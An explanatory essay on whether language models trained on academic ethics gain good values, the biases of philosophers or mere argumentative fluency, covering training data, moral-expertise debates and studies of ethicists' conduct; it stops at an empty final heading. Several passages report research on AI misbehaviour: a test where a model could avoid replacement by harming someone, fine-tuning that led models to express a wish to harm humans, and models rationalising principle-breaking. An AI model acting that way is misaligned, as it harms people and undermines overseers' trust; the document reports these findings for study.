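# What a language model learns from academic moral philosophy

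## Ethics texts in training data and three things a model could learn from them

Large language models are computer programs that learn to produce text from very large collections of human writing. A small part of that writing comes from academic moral philosophers, who argue in journal articles, books and reference works about what people ought to do and why. This work is called the ethics literature here, and it excludes scripture, novels and the codes of conduct that AI companies write for their own models. What a model learns from the philosophers matters because people ask models for advice about their lives, and companies let models carry out tasks with little supervision. A model could learn good values, the outlook of a small profession, or only skill at arguing for any side of a moral question.

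### How developers make a model

Pretraining comes first and takes longest. The developer gathers trillions of words, cuts them into tokens (whole words or pieces of words) and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. After every batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the right tokens would have received higher probabilities. In symbols, training lowers the average of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the token that actually came next and p is the probability the model gave it. The formula doesn't account for whether a sentence is true or whether its author believes it. Still, *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) explains that models learn the structure of language and broad knowledge about the world during this stage.

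Pretraining produces a base model, which can only continue text. Given the first half of an essay, it will write a plausible second half, whether the essay argues for or against lying.

Midtraining continues the text prediction for a shorter time, on documents the developer has picked more carefully. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers usually begin with fine-tuning, which means further training on a small, chosen set of examples, in this case sample conversations. They may then show the model pairs of answers in which one is better than the other, and finally reward it for answers that pass some check.

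The proportions are easiest to see in Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which released the data for every training stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, 100 billion of midtraining, and another 50 or 100 billion of long documents. For the larger model, these stages took about 47 days and post-training took about nine.

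Philosophy enters mainly during pretraining, in the web pages, academic papers and books that make up most of the data. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues put a source in pretraining if it was big enough to affect the model at that scale, and considered midtraining better for small but valuable sources. The ethics literature is a small source, but Olmo 3's midtraining data was mostly mathematics, code, question answering and worked reasoning, with 5% high-quality academic PDFs and 22.5% selected web pages. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), which reused Olmo 3's post-training conversations, reports that they covered safety, science, chat and instruction-following. A developer who wanted philosophers to have more influence could still give them a larger share of midtraining. Tice and colleagues changed their models' choices considerably at that stage with a small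 amount of text on a different subject, AI systems that behave well.

### The ethics literature as training text

Philosophers usually divide ethics into three branches. Metaethics is the study of what moral claims are, including whether "cruelty is wrong" states a fact or expresses an attitude, and how anyone could know. Normative theory is the search for general principles that distinguish right acts from wrong ones. Applied ethics covers particular questions such as abortion, the treatment of animals or the conduct of war. A model could master metaethics without forming any opinion on how to treat anyone. Applied ethics papers contain many verdicts, but most are disputed in other papers.

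Normative theory has three main families, and one case can show how they differ. A woman owes a rich friend money and has promised to repay it on Friday. On Thursday she learns that the same money would pay for a stranger's urgent operation.

- Consequentialism judges acts by their outcomes. A consequentialist weighs the good the operation would do against the friend's small loss and the damage to trust, and will probably tell her to pay for the operation.
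- Deontology centres on duties and rights. A deontologist holds that the promise gives the friend a claim to the money, which a larger benefit elsewhere does not automatically cancel.
- Virtue ethics starts from character. What would an honest and generous person do here, and what sort of person does she become by doing it?

None of the three families has majority support among philosophers, and the reference works reflect that. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, a free online work written by specialists, has an entry on each. *High-Level Text Preprocessing for Semantic Similarity Analysis of Discursive Texts* (2026), a paper on comparing documents by computer, uses those three entries partly because they are so close in length, between 12,801 and 13,259 words. A model that learned its ethics from them would see about the same number of words on each family.

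Philosophers also often state a view in order to reject it. A paper may spend four pages making the best available case that we owe nothing to distant strangers, much of it in the author's own voice, and then rebut it on the fifth. A human reader keeps track of which sentences the author endorses, but training rewards correct predictions equally on all five pages. To predict well throughout, a model has to learn both how to make the case and that a rebuttal tends to follow.

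Long texts make this harder. The models that Tice and colleagues trained could process only 2,048 tokens at a time during pretraining, or roughly 1,500 words, and midtraining raised the limit to 16,384 tokens. Under the pretraining limit, a 13,000-word encyclopedia entry is split into eight or nine pieces, so the explanation of a view can easily end up in one piece and its refutation in another.

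Hedging is another habit. Phrases such as "it seems", "other things being equal" and "at least in some cases" are common in the literature, sometimes because the author has real doubts and sometimes because a referee would object to anything blunter. The wording is the same in both cases, so a model may learn the phrasing without learning when doubt is warranted.

Moral philosophers also invent cases. In one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In another, you wake up to find your kidneys connected to a famous violinist, who will die if you unplug yourself. Philosophers build such cases to isolate one moral feature, so they stipulate that the facts are certain and that there are only two options. The cases are good practice in spotting what a judgement depends on, but poor practice in finding out what is going on, which takes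 up much of ordinary moral life. The famous ones also recur in paper after paper, so when a tester gives a model a trolley problem, the model may rely more on memory than on judgement.

Finally, most academic moral philosophy is about disputed questions. Hardly anyone publishes an article to show that torturing people for fun is wrong. Philosophers use that claim as a premise when arguing for something less obvious.

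### How much of it models see

The clearest figure comes from an old paper, *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021), which describes an 825 GiB English-language training collection that includes 2.38 GiB from PhilPapers, an international database of philosophy publications. Gao and colleagues took only open-access works, which they valued as high-quality academic writing and for their "abstract, conceptual discourse". A full pass over the collection used the PhilPapers portion twice, giving it a weight of 0.38%. At an average of 73 KiB per document, the portion held about 34,000 documents. These included works on logic and metaphysics, so the share of ethics was smaller still.

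Newer open collections are far larger, but few of them count philosophy separately. One that does so in part is the Common Pile, eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text. Kandpal and colleagues list 27,518 philosophy papers among the 6.25 million or so in its main set of research papers, or roughly 0.4%. They accepted only fully open licences, which excludes most of what the leading ethics journals print. The crawler that collected PDFs for Olmo 3 did not bypass paywalls. An ordinary journal article reaches collections like these only if the publisher made it free or the author posted a copy online.

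Ettinger and colleagues report that Olmo 3's own pretraining mix is 76.1% web pages, 13.6% academic PDFs, and 0.04% Wikipedia and Wikibooks, with code and mathematics making up the rest. If philosophy made up the same 0.4% of those PDFs (a guess, since the two teams gathered their papers differently), it would supply roughly 3.5 billion tokens, or about 0.06% of the whole mix. That is still the equivalent of more than twenty thousand books.

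Web pages add more ethics text, but the amount is hard to estimate from topic labels that group ethics with other subjects. *CORTEX* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sorted filtered web pages by topic and found that "Philosophy & Religion" accounted for 1.38% of the links between pages and topics, but religion may well be most of that. *Essential-Web v1.0* (Hojel, Pust and colleagues, 2025) classified 24 trillion tokens of web text using a scheme that treats "Philosophy and psychology" as one class. *Institutional Books 1.0* (2025), a collection from Harvard Library, files ethics under "Philosophy. Psychology. Religion".

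The mix of books and papers probably has a large effect on how much philosophy a model is trained on. In the scientific collection that *Data Darwinism Part I* (2026) describes, humanities and social subjects supply 59% of the tokens from books and only 7% of those from papers. The breakdown doesn't list philosophy separately, but a developer who trains on many books is likely to include more of it.

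Deliberate selection often works against philosophy. In *Data Darwinism Part II*, Mi, Shan and colleagues (2026) built a set of 504 billion tokens from mathematics, computer science, medicine and other sciences, and left out the "human-social" group, which includes philosophy. This was an experiment in data cleaning, not a proposed mixture for a complete model. But Ettinger and colleagues also sharply raised the share of science, mathematics and software when they used small trial models to choose the mix of web topics. Developers choose mixtures by test scores, which depend mostly on technical knowledge. Ettinger and colleagues also repeated the web pages that their quality filter rated highest, up to seven times. This could help philosophy, because a good encyclopedia entry might have more influence than its length suggests.

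All these figures describe open collections. Through 2025, the companies behind the leading models did not publish the makeup of their training data. Even developers who released their models for download rarely disclosed what went into them, and Hojel and colleagues saw the field becoming less transparent as datasets grew. EleutherAI, the research group that built the Pile, argues in its post *The Common Pile v0.1* that research on bias and on how training works is impossible without access to the data. Outsiders can test the strongest models but cannot trace an answer back to the texts behind it, so evidence about how philosophy texts affect a model's answers has to come mostly from smaller, open models.

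### Three outcomes and what each predicts

The possibilities from the opening paragraph need sharper definitions before any evidence can bear on them.

A model has *good values* if it judges well and acts accordingly, by standards that thoughtful people outside philosophy could also accept. There is no definitive set of correct answers to test this against, so researchers use substitutes, such as cases on which nearly everyone agrees or tests in which one option plainly harms someone.

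*Its authors' biases* are the views, emphases and blind spots that the model takes on from the people who wrote the texts. A view counts as a bias here if the model holds it because a particular group wrote the texts. It need not be an error, since philosophers may be right where they differ from the public.

*Fluent argument* without either means that the model can argue competently for whatever conclusion the request suggests but has no settled view on the question.

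| If the model took… | Survey answers | Quality of argument | Steadiness under irrelevant changes | Conduct when doing right is costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good values | Defensible to people of many backgrounds; may or may not match philosophers | High, and conclusions follow the stronger reasons | Same verdict whatever the order, names or wording | Does right and accepts the cost |
| Its authors' biases | Close to philosophers' answers, above all where these differ from the public's | High, with gaps where the profession has gaps | Wavers where philosophers waver | No firm prediction; holding a view is not acting on it |
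| Fluent argument | No stable pattern; answers follow the phrasing of the question | High for either side on request | Verdict moves, and a new justification moves with it | Fine words, while other training or the task's goal decides the act |

Quality of argument is the least informative column, because all three outcomes predict that it will be high. An excellent essay on promise-keeping shows only that the model learned from such essays. Survey answers can reveal philosophers' influence, but only on questions where philosophers and the public disagree. Both groups agree that cruelty is wrong, so a model's agreement is equally consistent with good values and inherited opinion.

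Consistency is a better test of whether a model has learned only to argue fluently. If its verdict on an act changes from wrong to excusable when the act moves from first to second in a list, with good reasons given both times, the reasons did not produce the verdict. Philosophers also show such order effects, so inconsistency alone cannot show that a model has no views.

How a model acts when doing the right thing requires a sacrifice comes closest to what people mean by values. A typical test puts the model in a simulated office, where it can serve its goal or avoid being replaced by harming someone. Post-training aims to make assistants behave well, so a model's refusal to do harm may have nothing to do with moral philosophy.

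These outcomes can occur together. One model could be reliably honest, share moral philosophers' preoccupation with trolley problems and their neglect of other topics, and still write a persuasive argument for any position a user names. It might have sound values about lying but simply take its values about animals from the philosophers. The mix could also change during training, if a base model that argues every side acquires firmer commitments when post-training turns it into an assistant.

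It is also possible that the ethics literature has a negligible effect on a model. Novels, court rulings and advice columns are full of moral judgement, and philosophy may add little to them if it makes up only a few hundredths of a percent of the training data. A direct test would train two models that differ only in whether their training data includes the philosophers' texts, and few published experiments have come close to this.

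## Why reading moral argument might or might not produce good values

Few experiments have tested whether a model gains good values from the ethics literature, so anyone who expects it to has to argue for it. The usual argument is that moral philosophers spend their careers on questions of right and wrong, so they should answer them better than most people do, and a model trained on their work should pick up some of that ability. Philosophers have disputed for more than fifty years whether they do answer such questions better. The claim about the model has separate problems, which concern motivation and what text prediction rewards.

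### Are moral philosophers moral experts?

In the mid-twentieth century, leading British philosophers tended to deny that moral philosophy offers moral guidance. A. J. Ayer held that moral theories explain what people are doing when they make moral judgements and are neutral about which judgements to make. C. D. Broad wrote that moral philosophers have no special information about right and wrong that the public lacks.

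Peter Singer attacked this view in *Moral Experts* (1972). His example is whether to eat meat. To answer that well, you need to know how much animals can suffer, how farmers raise and slaughter them, and how a vegetarian diet affects human health and the world's food supply. You then have to decide which of these facts matter, combine them with your moral views, and watch for the bias that comes from liking meat. He argues that someone who knows moral concepts and arguments, and has time to think, should reach a well-founded answer more often than someone without that knowledge and time.

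Archard (2011), in *Why moral philosophers are not and should not be moral experts*, dismisses several familiar objections to the idea that moral philosophers are moral experts, including that they disagree so much. Archard's own objection is that philosophers ultimately base even a highly developed theory on common-sense morality, the basic precepts that ordinary people already know and live by. Philosophers may be the only people who can develop those precepts into a full set of judgements, but Archard thinks that autonomy and democracy give philosophers reason not to want others to defer to them. If moral theories do rest on common-sense morality, a model could find the same foundations in novels and advice columns, and philosophy would mainly add order and detail.

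Gordon (2014), in *Moral Philosophers Are Moral Experts! A Reply to David Archard*, rejects the argument from common sense against moral philosophers' expertise. Lohmar (2021), in *Future Selves and Present Moral Philosophers*, argues for that expertise directly. Before an important moral decision, most of us gather facts, think about similar cases and talk to people we respect, because we expect our later selves to judge better. Lohmar imagines an ordinary person who gets far more time, then the best texts on the question and the skill to assess them, then colleagues who attack her conclusions until she has fixed the weak points. Lohmar thinks each addition should make her more reliable, and by the end she has everything a moral philosopher has. Most philosophers would probably agree. *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise*, a survey of 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries, found that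 the vast majority believe in moral expertise and think philosophical training helps people acquire it, though philosophers are hardly neutral judges of the value of their own training.

A more modest view of moral expertise fits language models better. In *How moral philosophers can help society*, Mintz-Woo (2025) distinguishes strong moral experts, who know the correct moral position, from weak ones, who know a range of positions that might be correct. Both can work out what follows from the positions they know. Mintz-Woo credits philosophers only with weak expertise, partly because nobody has a reliable way to tell which group holds the true beliefs. Mintz-Woo also accepts the odd consequence that a person could become a weak expert purely by keeping fully up to date with moral philosophy. That comes close to describing a language model, and it matches the fluent-argument outcome.

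Singer's best-known argument shows how much weak expertise leaves undecided. Most people think it would be seriously wrong to let a child drown in a shallow pond to save an expensive pair of shoes, yet most don't condemn someone who fails to save a distant child's life at a similar cost. In *From Moral Neutrality to Effective Altruism*, Singer (2015) grants that a reader can avoid concluding that both are wrong by deciding that it isn't wrong to let the first child drown. The argument shows that the two beliefs are hard to reconcile, but not which one to give up. Nearly all human readers settle that by their firm conviction that the child in the pond must be saved. A model that had learned only the logic would have no reason to keep one belief rather than the other.

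### Knowing what is right and being moved to do it

Suppose the literature did give a model accurate moral beliefs. It might still not act on them.

Gilbert Ryle, whom Singer answers in the 1972 article, thought that knowing the difference between right and wrong involves caring about it. He said people don't forget the difference but can stop caring about it. Singer replies that caring is essential but not enough. If a wealthy man overpays you, for example, you could tell him or give the money to famine relief. Honesty and charity conflict here, so a person who cares about both still has to think. Models raise the opposite worry, that they might do this thinking well without anything that plays the role of caring.

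Philosophers have two main positions on how moral judgement and motivation connect. Motivational internalists believe that anyone who genuinely judges that she ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it (*Normative Judgments Motivation and Evolution*). Externalists think a person can genuinely make that judgement without being motivated. On their view, a moral judgement motivates only someone who has a relevant desire (Finlay 2012, *Metaethics*). Bromwich (2013) notes that externalists cite psychopaths and people with depression as everyday evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* discusses a purer case, the amoralist, who is apparently rational and strong-willed and seems to make moral judgements, but is completely indifferent to them.

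A model might write a fine essay against deceiving customers and then deceive one in a simulated sale. An externalist can say that the model judged deception wrong but lacked the desire to avoid it. An internalist has to say that it never really made the judgement. Internalism offers some hope, because a model that truly came to judge deception wrong would be motivated to avoid it, but we could not tell from its essays whether it had made that judgement.

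Aristotle thought that people become good through practice, and he criticized those who preferred theory. In translations collected by the quotations site WIST, he compares them to patients who listen carefully to the doctor and then ignore the orders. Broad made a similar point, that nobody learns golf from the mathematics of a ball in flight. In Book 10 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle adds that a virtuous character depends on delighting in and hating the right things, and that educators steer the young by pleasure and pain. Some of what people learn this way may never be written down. *Rethinking Moral Expertise* (Priaulx, Weinel and Wrigley, 2014) bases its account of expertise on tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that people have trouble putting into words.

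By Aristotle's standard, pretraining on ethics papers gives a model practice at writing ethics papers. Post-training is more like a moral education, because the developer rewards some of the model's own responses over others. But unlike Aristotle's patients, who listen to the doctor without following the advice, a model can change its behavior because of a description alone. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many rewordings of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to answer as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. That statement described how a particular assistant behaves, whereas articles on honesty discuss what people ought to do, often to dispute claims about it, and seldom say that anyone in particular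 is honest.

### What text prediction rewards

The training formula from the previous section has a consequence for disputed questions. For a single choice between continuations, the average loss is the cross-entropy

H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) log₂ q(x),

where p(x) is how often continuation x really comes next and q(x) is the probability the model gives it. Logarithms to base 2 give the answer in bits.

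Suppose that of 100 papers on whether it is always wrong to break a promise for a slightly better outcome, 60 defend the claim and 40 attack it, and nothing before the verdict indicates which it will be. A model that gives the two verdicts probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 has an average loss of 0.6 × 0.74 + 0.4 × 1.32, or about 0.97 bits. An even split gives a loss of 1 bit. Putting 0.9 on the majority verdict raises the loss to 1.42 bits, because the loss is large on each of the 40 papers that reach the other verdict, and complete certainty makes it infinite. Matching the actual split is best whatever the proportions, because cross-entropy equals the unavoidable uncertainty in the papers plus a penalty that disappears only when the predicted probabilities match the actual proportions. The best predictor has therefore learned how the debate divides without taking a side in it.

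The calculation doesn't depend on who is right. If the 40 critics had much better arguments, the best prediction would still be 0.6. A person who trusted philosophers could infer more from the same papers. If each author independently had a 60% chance of being right, someone who started with no opinion and saw a 60–40 split could be more than 99% sure that the majority was correct. Real philosophers teach and read one another, so their opinions are far from independent and the split is weaker evidence, but prediction doesn't reward drawing even the weaker conclusion. If a developer included the 40 critical papers twice, the best prediction would also drop from 0.6 to about 0.43, even though the copies add no new arguments.

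A model learns right answers from predicting text more easily when writers mostly agree on them. Marks and colleagues point out that a model has to learn multiplication to continue a worked solution to 347 × 28. The moral counterpart would be a claim that philosophers use as a premise because almost nobody disputes it. Any good values a model learns from philosophers may therefore come mostly from what they take for granted.

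### What could make a model take a side

Context is the simplest influence. Suppose that 50 of the 100 authors identify themselves as deontologists in the first paragraph, and that 45 of these defend the claim, compared with 15 of the other 50. A model that uses this clue predicts a defense with probability 0.9 for the deontologists and 0.3 for the rest, which cuts the average loss to about 0.68 bits. Training therefore rewards a model for inferring what kind of author is writing and continuing as that author would, so a user who sounds like a deontologist may get a deontologist's answer.

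A technical setting can have a similar effect. If a developer sets the program to always choose the most probable continuation, a 60–40 split between two views produces the majority view every time, which is easy to mistake for conviction.

Post-training could produce something more stable. Marks and colleagues, writing for the AI company Anthropic, argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, or personas, because predicting what people write requires some model of their beliefs and desires. Post-training then refines one character, the Assistant, who answers users. Each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like, so training on an answer to a question makes the Assistant more like the sort of person who would give that answer.

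A strict version of the idea treats post-training as roughly Bayesian:

P(character | answer) ∝ P(answer | character) × P(character).

Suppose the Assistant could be either a conscientious adviser or a debater who will argue any side, with an initial 30% probability that it is the adviser. In a training example, the Assistant refuses to help a user cheat a business partner. The adviser would refuse 90% of the time and the debater 50%. One such example raises the probability of the adviser to 44%, and five raise it to 89%. A polished essay on promise-keeping, which both characters would write equally well, leaves the probability unchanged. If post-training works anything like this, teaching an assistant to write better moral philosophy would do little to improve its character.

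Some of the evidence for personas comes from training whose effects spread much further than expected. Models trained to insert security flaws into code also produced text expressing a desire to harm humans. This broader change did not occur when the training requests explicitly asked for insecure code, presumably because following an instruction is not a sign of malice.

Marks and colleagues also report a coin-flip test that bears on the prediction argument. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message that promised one of two tasks depending on a coin toss, either a dice problem or a program for poisoning a city's water supply as harmfully as possible. The message broke off just before the result, and the model had to continue it. It wrote the outcome that led to the dice problem 88% of the time and the other outcome 1% of the time. Across 50 such pairings, the post-trained model strongly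 favored outcomes that led to the tasks it preferred, while the base model typically gave each outcome a probability of about 50%. So post-training had added a preference that affected even text written in the user's voice. The test doesn't show where the preference came from, and a model probably doesn't need academic philosophy to learn to avoid a task as harmful as poisoning a city.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how fully personas explain an assistant's behaviour. They cite small models that seem to have learned to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch during fine-tuning, and they think much longer post-training could give models goals that don't belong to any persona.

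Their account also gives a reason to expect little from the ethics literature. Early in post-training, a model learns that the Assistant is an AI, so it draws on the AIs in its training data, including HAL 9000 and the Terminator. Marks and colleagues recommend adding stories about AIs that behave admirably, and experiments by Tice and colleagues support this recommendation. Moral philosophers write mostly about what humans should do, so a model could learn all of their work without applying it to itself.

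### Moral concepts as a foundation for later learning

A more hopeful argument is that a small amount of philosophy could have a large influence. Human writing is full of betrayal, obligation, mercy and repair. A model that already had these concepts could recognise a broken promise in a novel and in a business email as the same kind of thing. It would keep learning about morality from text that never mentions it, whereas a model without the concepts would learn only what happened. A developer who accepted this argument would start with simple ideas such as harm, trust and deception, and then show them in many settings. The developer would later add conflicts between norms, and then characters who keep their commitments under pressure.

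The claim about timing has some indirect support. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used the same safety interventions throughout and varied only when in pretraining they introduced them. Starting 20% to 60% of the way through often produced the most robust models, and the advantage was clearest after further fine-tuning. However, they were testing safety training, not whether moral concepts help a model learn from novels.

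Even if the argument is right, journal articles seem a poor choice for the early stages. A paper on whether a promise made under threat is binding assumes that the reader knows what promises are and why they matter, and children's stories would teach that better. The ethics literature is more useful later, when the model is learning about conflicts between norms, because it covers them far better than most writing does. By then the model would need to have learned from other texts that the norms matter.

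### Skill in argument as a means of rationalisation

Reading moral philosophy could also make a model worse. In *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2017) say that a person rationalises when something that is poor evidence for a conclusion, such as self-interest, leads her to favour that conclusion and then biases her search for reasons. In one example, a newspaper seller gives Dana a $20 bill in change instead of a $1 bill. She tells herself that he should be more careful, that some of last week's papers were wet, and that nearly everyone keeps extra change. If she had seen someone else keep the extra money, she would have thought it plainly wrong.

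Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2018) compare rationalisation to crime, which requires a motive and an opportunity. Both are present in ethics, since people care about the answers and can rarely prove them. Expertise may increase the opportunity. Schwitzgebel and Ellis suggest that an ethicist who wants to steal a library book can find a superficially plausible excuse in half a dozen moral theories. They also cite evidence that intelligent people favour their own side about as much as others do, and that ethicists follow their stated views no more closely than other professors do.

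A model can learn from moral philosophy how to rationalize, but predicting text gives it no motive to do so, because it has no stake in which conclusion is reached. Rewards can create a motive. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) reports that models trained towards goals that conflicted with their later written principles produced plausible justifications for breaking those principles. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) found that 13 models overwhelmingly used the language of mature moral reasoning, but that in some of them the justification did not match the chosen action. Neither result shows that moral philosophy is the cause, since models can also learn to make excuses from the writing of lawyers, politicians and newspaper columnists.

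A model could pass on a rationalisation without any motive of its own. Schwitzgebel and Ellis imagine that Dana later sees Julio keep extra change at a café and reasons, impartially this time, that it must be fine because it was fine when she did it. A model that learns from a philosopher's self-serving conclusion is in much the same position. Kant argued that women and servants should not vote, and Schwitzgebel and Ellis suspect that sexism and class prejudice came before the argument. A model trained on the passage is exposed only to the argument, because the prejudice isn't among the stated reasons.

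Schwitzgebel and Ellis don't think all moral reasoning is like this. Some people have accepted Singer's conclusion that they should give away most of their wealth, and presumably few of them wanted it to be true. Critics can also expose a bad argument whatever its author's motives, although Schwitzgebel and Ellis doubt this works well when a whole profession favors the same conclusion.

They suggest two questions for spotting a rationalisation. Would the person have kept the belief if this justification had not been available? Would the justification have seemed good enough without a preference for its conclusion? Both are hard to answer about Dana because nobody can rerun her morning without the $20. A tester can rerun a model with its original argument ruled out, or with the goal that favoured one verdict removed, and see whether the verdict changes. This would not expose a rationalisation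 the model had learned from a text, because the motive was the author's.

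## Studies of how professional ethicists behave and judge

If studying moral philosophy makes people morally better, professional ethicists should show the effect. Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, and Joshua Rust of Stetson University have spent years looking for it, usually by comparing ethicists with philosophers who work on other subjects and with professors from other departments. None of their studies involves a language model, but they are relevant here because ethicists write the ethics literature and have read more of it, over a longer time, than any other group.

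### Library books, votes and emails

Ethicists are few and scattered, and people tend to describe their own conduct too favorably. Schwitzgebel and Rust therefore relied where they could on evidence of behavior that ethicists had left without knowing anyone would study it.

*The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason* (Rust and Schwitzgebel, 2013) describes the first of these studies, which looked at missing library books. Schwitzgebel searched the online catalogues of 32 leading academic libraries for 275 fairly obscure philosophy books, the kind that mostly specialists borrow. Of the ethics books that were off the shelf, 8.5% were missing or more than a year overdue, compared with 5.7% of the other philosophy books. Older classics of ethics also went missing more often than comparable classics in other fields. The catalogues don't show who had the books, and some of the borrowers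 were presumably students.

Voting records from five US states show that ethicists voted about as often as other philosophers and professors from other departments, at about 1.1 times a year. Political scientists voted 10–15% more often, so the method could detect differences between groups.

Schwitzgebel and Rust also sent professors short emails that appeared to be from undergraduates, asking about office hours or an upcoming course. Ethicists answered 62%, other philosophers 59% and professors in other fields 58%. Even with more than 3,000 emails, differences that small could easily be due to chance.

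At meetings of the American Philosophical Association, audiences in ethics sessions talked during papers, slammed doors and left cups behind about as often as other audiences. The association had no way to enforce its registration fee, and speakers and other participants in ethics sessions were no more likely to have paid it than those in other sessions (74% against 76%). Audiences in environmental ethics sessions left less rubbish, but the sample was only 67 people.

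Philosophers rated ethicists' behavior only slightly better than that of other philosophers. At a 2007 meeting, 35% of questionnaire respondents thought ethicists behaved better than other philosophers, 46% about the same and 19% worse. A separate group rated particular colleagues, whom the researchers picked by alphabetical order. In that group, 44% rated the ethicist above a specialist in metaphysics or epistemology, and 30% below. Most of this advantage came from respondents who worked on ethics themselves.

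*The Behavior of Ethicists* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014) lists 18 measures, including several from the survey described below. Only the library study showed ethicists behaving worse. Two measures of charity gave conflicting results, and the other 15 measures showed no significant difference. In 18 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce at least one significant result about 60% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁸), so the missing books are weak evidence that ethicists behave worse than their colleagues.

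Because small differences could still add up, Schwitzgebel and Rust pooled 17 of the measures, with 8,477 observations of ethicists and 9,568 of other philosophers. Ethicists broke the relevant norm 20.8% of the time and other philosophers 21.1%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 1.5 points in the ethicists' favour to 0.8 points against them. The conference and email studies dominate that total, but the difference was still small when every measure had equal weight, at 30.1% for ethicists and 31.0% for other philosophers.

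### What ethicists think and do about meat and charity

None of this shows whether ethicists live up to their own principles. To find out, Schwitzgebel and Rust surveyed 980 professors in the same five states in early 2009 for *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2011). They received replies from 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 other professors. The survey covered eight issues: membership of academic societies, voting, keeping in touch with one's mother, eating meat, organ and blood donation, answering student emails, charity, and honesty in answering surveys.

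Respondents rated actions on a nine-point scale from "very morally bad" to "very morally good" before describing their own conduct. The online form had no back button, so they could not soften a rating after admitting to behavior that conflicted with it. For several issues, Schwitzgebel and Rust asked a general question that was easy to fudge and a specific one that was harder to fudge. For example, they asked how many meals a week included the meat of mammals, and then whether last night's dinner included any.

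The researchers had expected the largest differences in eating meat and giving to charity, because ethicists write about both and anyone can tell whether they have acted on their conclusions.

| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Meat of mammals** | | | |
| Rated eating it regularly as morally bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Ate it at the last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
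| Average meals with it per week | 4.1 | 4.6 | 5.3 |
| Reported never eating it | 27% | 20% | 13% |
| **Charity** | | | |
| Rated giving 10% of income as morally good | 89% | 85% | 73% |
| Said a typical professor need not give | 9% | 24% | 25% |
| Average share others said a professor should give | 5.9% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Reported giving nothing in 2008 | 4% | 10% | 6% |
| Average share of income given, among givers | 3.7% | 2.6% | 3.6% |
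| Returned the survey with no donation offered | 59% | 59% | 52% |
| Returned it when a $10 donation was offered | 59% | 67% | 55% |

Ethicists were three times as likely as professors outside philosophy to condemn eating meat, but the two groups ate fairly similar dinners. Among the ethicists who condemned eating meat, 27% had eaten it the evening before. About 16% of all the ethicists had therefore both condemned it and eaten it that evening, compared with roughly 4% of the other professors, few of whom condemned it.

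The meat figures are weaker evidence of hypocrisy than they seem. Among professors outside philosophy, 23% of those who condemned eating meat had eaten it the previous evening, compared with 51% of those who didn't condemn it. If ethicists on each side of the question had eaten meat at those same rates, the total would have been 0.60 × 23% + 0.40 × 51%, or about 34%, and the actual figure was 37%. Stricter opinions would therefore have lowered the ethicists' rate by only about 11 points from the other professors' 45%, and a survey of this size can easily miss a difference like that. Ethicists look worse beside other philosophers, since they condemned meat more often and ate it at least as often.

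Some respondents also seem to have understated how much meat they ate. Of those who reported one meat meal a week, 21% had eaten meat the previous evening, though we should expect at most one in seven, or 14%. The ethicists' higher rate of strict vegetarianism may be real, but there is some reason to doubt the weekly averages.

Ethicists had the most demanding principles about charity but reported giving about as much as professors outside philosophy. The correlation between how much they thought a professor should give and how much they reported giving was also weaker, at 0.33 for ethicists, 0.46 for other philosophers and 0.62 for other professors. The only direct test of generosity was an offer to half the sample of a $10 donation to a charity of their choice if they completed the survey. The offer made no difference to the ethicists' response rate. It clearly raised the rate only among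 the other philosophers, the group that reported giving least, so the offer and the self-reports can't both be good measures of generosity.

Across all the issues, ethicists' conduct matched their stated views about as well as other professors' did. The combined correlation was 0.20 for ethicists, 0.24 for other philosophers and 0.16 for professors outside philosophy, and the differences were well within chance. Ethicists differed from the other groups in holding some stricter principles.

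### Replications in Europe and China

In 2019 Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. On most issues, the ethicists again reported behaving no better than their colleagues. Their principles were not consistently stricter either, and on some issues ethicists and other philosophers were more lenient than professors in other fields. The exception was eating meat, which the ethicists condemned more often and also reported doing less. The American survey had not clearly shown this difference in behavior.

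Hou, Ding and Yu (2022), in *The moral behavior of ethics professors*, ran another version in mainland China, with added questions on Confucian virtues such as keeping appointments. Ethicists reported about the same conduct as other professors on most issues, but they reported fewer meat meals a week than professors outside philosophy (5.2 against 6.6). Of the ethicists, 76% said they paid dues to their academic society, against about 43% of the other groups, though the professors outside philosophy gave paying dues the highest moral rating.

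Only five of the 368 Chinese respondents, one of them an ethicist, rated eating meat as morally bad, while a majority of ethicists in the American survey did. Whether philosophers condemn eating meat depends heavily on where they work and probably on what they read, so a model trained mainly on English-language ethics may learn a view that ethicists elsewhere don't share.

Both replications relied on what professors said about themselves. The Chinese response rate was only 8%, and ethicists were about three times as likely to reply as other professors. Still, the main American result has now appeared in three quite different academic cultures, and two teams other than Schwitzgebel and Rust's have found it.

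### Did the studies measure the right things?

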